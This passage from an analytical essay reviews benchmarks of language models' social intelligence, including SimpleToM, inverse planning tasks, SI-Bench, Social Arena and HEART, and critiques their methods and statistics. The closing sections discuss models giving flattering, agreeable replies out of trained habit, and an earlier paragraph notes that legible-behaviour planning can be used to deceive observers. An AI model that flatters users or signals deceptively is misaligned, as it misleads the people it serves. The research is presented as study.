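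Developers may need social tests even if social intelligence isn't a separate ability. At a correlation of .80, academic scores leave 36% of the variation in social scores unexplained. A company choosing between two models needs to know how each one behaves with customers, and it doesn't matter much for that choice whether the remaining differences come from a distinct ability, from training or from the model's manner.

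A correlation across models doesn't show what happens when a developer changes one model, which also weakens the argument for separate training. Social and academic scores might rise together only because developers invest in both, in which case extra mathematics training wouldn't improve a model's conversations. Or the scores might be weakly correlated because the tests are poor, even though training in reasoning would improve both abilities.

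Developers could settle this with a training experiment like the one suggested for communication. They would train one copy of a model on social situations and another on mathematics, then compare both with the original. If each copy improved only in the area it was trained on, and did so on new questions in more than one format, there would be a strong case for training the two abilities separately. If the mathematics copy also became better at working out what Jamie needs, developers could do less social training.

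## Whether models that understand a situation also act well in it

Suppose Alex has heard that the company is about to close Jamie's department, and Jamie hasn't. Alex might be able to say that Jamie doesn't know, but still be puzzled that Jamie isn't looking for another job. He might know that he should break the news gently, but blurt it out anyway. Or he might break it well, then make the next half-hour worse by repeatedly telling Jamie how sorry he is.

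Goleman argued that reading people well doesn't guarantee acting well towards them. Blurting out the news and repeating the sympathy are failures of that kind. Being puzzled about the job search is different, because there Alex has misread Jamie. Language models make mistakes that resemble all three, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Predicting what an uninformed person will do

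Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use what they know about a character's beliefs. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
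- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "notices" and "believes", so a model has to infer that nobody can see through a closed can. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three crowd workers had approved on every point. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
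|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% is far too low to come from guessing. The models often answered as if Mary knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a heavy toolbox with a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, when he would probably offer to help carry it. On a sample of 50 stories, people were much more consistent across the three questions.

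Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5, from August 2025, did worse on the last two questions than o1-preview, which is almost a year older. GPT-5 is the newest model in the study, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

The older models could make the inference when something prompted them to. When Gu and colleagues included a model's answer to the first question in the prompt for the others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judging it. GPT-4o still judged only 42% of cases correctly. When the prompt also told the models to think about what each person is aware of, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all scored between 91% and 97% on both questions. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less. This looks like a gap between maximal and typical performance, since the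 models had the ability but usually didn't use it.

The main character in the stories is always unaware, so "no" is always the right answer to the first question. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, got 92% on it, while a version three times the size got 62%. A tendency to answer "no" explains this better than understanding does, and may have raised the larger models' scores too. The question about behaviour doesn't have this weakness, because its options change with the story.

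The wrong prediction is also usually the responsible thing to do, such as reporting the mould or avoiding the snake. A model trained to give safe advice may therefore recommend what Mary should do instead of predicting what she will do. Stories with hidden good news would help to check this. If someone gives away a coat with a winning lottery ticket in the pocket, neither answer is more cautious than the other.

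Whatever the cause, predicting behaviour is still part of social awareness, so the results don't show a gap between awareness and facility. But they show how failing to use an inference could lead to bad conduct. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant that has read complaints about a growth hormone in a restaurant's burgers. It doesn't warn its user, a professional athlete who eats there, because it assumes he knows about the complaints too.

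### Acting so that others can read one's aims

*Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind *Social Arena*) tested understanding and acting in similar settings. In its *inverse reasoning* task, someone walks around a small campus looking for lunch. Only four of the five food trucks come each day, and the walker can see only the squares next to him. The test-taker has to infer his preferences from his route. If he looks at all four trucks and then goes back to one he passed earlier, he was probably hoping for the missing truck, and the one he chose is his second favourite.

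In the *inverse inverse planning* task, the test-taker chooses a route for someone who is being watched. Carol wants a hamburger, not coffee, and wants David to realise this from her route as early as possible, without walking much further than she has to. The test-taker picks one of four routes for her. The shortest may leave David unsure for a while. Another goes right up to the coffee shop and then turns away, which is clear but long. The route the researchers consider best makes a small early detour that rules out the coffee shop.

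Wang and colleagues describe both tasks with one recursive model based on Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. In a simplified example, a person's first step can only be straight ahead or to the side. Suppose that at order 0, where people aren't thinking about an observer, they step to the side on 20% of trips to the burger bar and 5% of trips to the coffee shop.

At order 1, David interprets the step. If he starts out thinking that the two destinations are equally likely, his belief that Carol wants a burger becomes

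side: .20 ÷ (.20 + .05) = .80

straight: .80 ÷ (.80 + .95) = .457

At order 2, Carol takes David's reasoning into account and chooses each step in proportion to how strongly it would suggest a burger. She then steps to the side with probability

.80 ÷ (.80 + .457) = .64,

compared with .20 before. By the same calculation, someone who wants coffee and thinks about David goes straight ahead 73% of the time. If David guesses "burger" after a side step and "coffee" otherwise, he is right 57.5% of the time when people ignore him and 68% of the time when they take him into account. The model can continue to order 3, where David allows for Carol's planning, and so on.

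The full model also makes longer routes less likely. If the extra distance halves its weight, the probability of the side step falls to .40 ÷ (.40 + .457) = .47, so Carol goes straight slightly more often than not.

Wang and colleagues gave the tasks to 75 people and to GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4 inferred the walker's preferences entirely correctly 21% of the time, compared with 48% for people who read the same text. After one worked example, these figures rose to 41% and 64%. However, GPT-4 improved only on problems of the same type as the example, where it reached 92%, while people improved on every type. In the planning task, people generally chose the small detour. GPT-4 leaned towards the shortest route, and the worked example hardly changed that. The researchers conclude that the models reasoned at order 0 and people at order 2 or above.

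That conclusion is too firm for the planning task. The researchers' model can produce any of the four routes, depending on how much the walker minds distance and how urgently she wants to be understood. Someone who takes the shortest route may have considered David and decided that the detour wasn't worth it. GPT-4 was also much worse than people at inferring preferences, so the results don't show good understanding paired with poor action. The most suggestive result is that an example improved GPT-4's reading of others but not its signalling, though the models tested are now several generations old.

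Later work suggests one way to improve how well models understand a situation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) used a language model to propose possible beliefs and actions, and a Bayesian calculation to weigh them. This method helped smaller models the most.

Behavior that is easy to read can still be dishonest. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which introduced the planning idea, used it to animate a robot, and viewers could tell more easily whether the robot was helping or hindering. The same method made an animated figure appear to haul a heavy box when the box was light. The Alex who wants to hire Jamie cheaply needs this skill too, because he has to look like a concerned friend.

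### Good analyses and weaker replies

*SI-Bench*, the test built on real conversations from a Chinese app, comes closer to testing the case where Alex knows what Jamie needs but says the wrong thing. Its graders scored each model's analysis of the other person separately from its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.0 out of 10 for identifying the person's motive and the human expert scored 5.7, but the expert's replies scored higher. *SI-Bench* calls this a "thought-action gap".

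Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because an analysis earned full marks only if it showed deep insight. The models wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the expert, who may not have written down everything they understood. The models' analyses were weakest for euphemism, ambiguity, sarcasm and vagueness, where the words alone don't reveal what the person means.

One model shows the opposite pattern. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character scored only 2.6 for identifying motives, by far the lowest, but its replies averaged 5.0. GPT-4o scored 5.6 for motives and 4.5 for replies. The conversations were chosen for their difficulty, so if acting well depends on reading people, as Goleman holds, Doubao shouldn't have given better replies than GPT-4o. He could answer that a model may respond to something it can't put into words, as people often do, in which case a written analysis would be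 a poor measure of awareness.

Across the eight models, the average score for reading the other person (motive, cause and emotional attitude) has a correlation of .50 with the score for direct replies. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.32 to .89, so understanding might matter a great deal for replies or hardly at all.

Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the far larger dataset in *Social Arena*. They argue that acting, rather than understanding, is the "true bottleneck" of social intelligence, because six of the ten most common criteria in the annotators' comments concern behaviour. They used a language model to split the comments into 51,203 separate judgements, such as whether a reply showed initiative. They then sorted these into role-playing, understanding of mental states, and behaviour, and grouped similar ones to form the criteria.

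But 60 of the 100 criteria concern behaviour, so a random selection would average six in ten. The categories are also loose. "Understanding" includes whether a reply soothes someone, which is an action, and "behaviour" includes logical reasoning.

Annotators also had more reason to comment on behaviour. Every reply contains some behaviour, but a model discusses only a few of the seven kinds of mental state, and annotators left a kind blank if neither model mentioned it. Annotators were instructed to prefer a correct analysis only if it led to noticeably better behaviour, and to mark a tie if it didn't.

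The tone of the comments is better evidence than their number, because annotators could praise behaviour as well as criticise it. Most comments on behaviour were negative, particularly those about calming conflicts and seeing matters through. Wang and colleagues report that comments on understanding were overwhelmingly negative too. Only role-playing drew a fairly even balance of positive and negative comments. This suggests that models have trouble with both understanding and acting, and gives little reason to single out acting.

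The team could test its conclusion more directly with votes it already has, because annotators judged the mental-state analysis and the behaviour separately. If the model with the better analysis often lost on behaviour, the problem would be in acting on that understanding. For stronger evidence, researchers could give a model an accurate account of what Jamie feels and see whether its reply improves. A large improvement would mean that poor understanding had limited the original reply.

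### From one reply to a conversation

*HEART* (2026) tests how well people and models give emotional support, using 300 conversations that each stop just before the supporter's next message. For each conversation, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 each wrote that message. Raters who didn't know the source compared the messages in pairs. They preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied.

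Leading models beat the average person elsewhere but only matched people in 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant to help. In these, the human supporters more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat reassurance and suggestions. Twenty conversations are too few for a precise comparison, and *HEART* treats this part as exploratory.

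People also used a wider range of strategies overall. The study sorted messages into 15 strategies, such as asking for clarification or reframing a problem. The most and least used strategies were 60 percentage points apart for people and 71 to 80 points apart for the model families. Combining 12 people's messages would somewhat even out their individual habits, since one person may always ask questions and another always offer advice. A fairer comparison would measure how much each person and each model varies from one conversation to the next.

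A habit like reassurance does more damage over a whole conversation than in one message. The first "That sounds really hard" may comfort Jamie, but by the fifth he may suspect that Alex isn't listening. *HEART* can't detect this, because models never continue a conversation that contains their own earlier messages. *NICE* found that models were weakest at communication, but it too used single written questions. Researchers could measure the difference by having the same models write both single replies and whole conversations in the same scenes, then checking whether the rankings agree.

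### Whether scores predict how users fare

Someone choosing a model for a counselling service wants to know whether the service's users will be better off. *SimpleToM*, *SI-Bench*, *Social Arena* and *HEART* don't answer this question of criterion validity, because none of them follows real users. *HEART* measures how empathetic a message sounds to an outside rater. It acknowledges that a slightly awkward message stating a hard truth might do more good than one that sounds more empathetic, and calls for studies that link such scores to well-being over time.

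A score based on users' preferences could favour models that leave them worse off. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users preferred agreeable models that left them less willing to repair a conflict. The experiments compared kinds of reply, not models with high and low test scores, so they don't show how well any test predicts outcomes.

A direct study would assign people at random to different models and check how those people were doing some weeks later. For someone in Jamie's position, it might record whether he had spoken to his manager, how many weekends he was working and how he was sleeping. Recruiting enough people would be difficult, and the study would also need many models. If 10,000 people used four models, the researchers would know a lot about those models but have only four test scores to compare with the outcomes. Even a correlation of .90 would have a 95% confidence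 interval from about −.45 to nearly 1.

Researchers could instead score individual conversations and check whether people who received higher-scoring replies did better. This would provide thousands of data points, but conversations with users who are easier to help may score higher for that reason. It would also test the scoring method rather than the ranking of models, so a company could use the result to monitor its chatbot but not to decide which model to buy.

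Either study should include a test of general ability for comparison. *HEART* describes emotional support as a distinct ability, but across 15 models its scores correlated at .70 with an index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. If that index predicted users' well-being just as well, a company could skip the emotional-support test. The comparison would also be a useful independent check, because researchers at Hippocratic AI helped write *HEART* and the company's model, Polaris 4.0, ranked second on it.

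### Ability and habit

A poor reply doesn't show whether a model was unable to give a better one or has learned to prefer a different kind. Suppose Jamie was wrong to snap at a junior colleague, and he asks Alex whether he was right. A model playing Alex says that anyone would have snapped after three weekends at work. The model may have missed the colleague's side of the story, or seen it but been unable to find a tactful way to raise it. It may also be able to raise it tactfully, but training on human preferences has made reassurance its usual response.

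A tester can separate these explanations by using the same scene three times. First the model replies without special instructions. Then it replies after the tester tells it to be honest, even if Jamie won't like the answer. Finally it chooses between its first reply and a frank, kind one that a person wrote.

| First reply | Reply when told to be honest | Choice between replies | Likely explanation |
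|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Frank and kind | Frank one | Habit |
| Flattering | Frank but hurtful | Frank one | Lack of skill in wording |
| Flattering | Still flattering | Flattering one | Poor understanding, or a very strong habit |

The last row remains ambiguous because a model's habit of agreeing can affect its choices as well as its replies. It would help to ask the model what the junior colleague probably felt, since it can answer that without criticising Jamie.

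Some earlier results suggest that models are too agreeable out of habit. In Isley and colleagues' study, the model that softened blunt comments rarely changed the verdict, so at least one model can be both candid and tactful when asked. On SESI, models did better with a disagreeable persona than with an agreeable one. *HEART* warns that training models only on which reply people prefer may make them uniformly warm, and suggests also rewarding accurate interpretation, well-judged challenge and appropriate boundaries.

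However, instructions don't test habit alone, because they also give the model information. Telling a model to be honest hints that there is something unwelcome to say, just as the reminders in *SimpleToM* hinted that Mary's ignorance mattered. A tester can reduce this problem by giving the same instruction in scenes where Jamie did nothing wrong, because a model that has only taken the hint will find fault with him there too.

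A developer may be able to change a model's habit with a standing instruction, but a missing skill needs more training. For a counselling service, the model's replies under its normal settings matter most, because users are unlikely to add an instruction to be frank.
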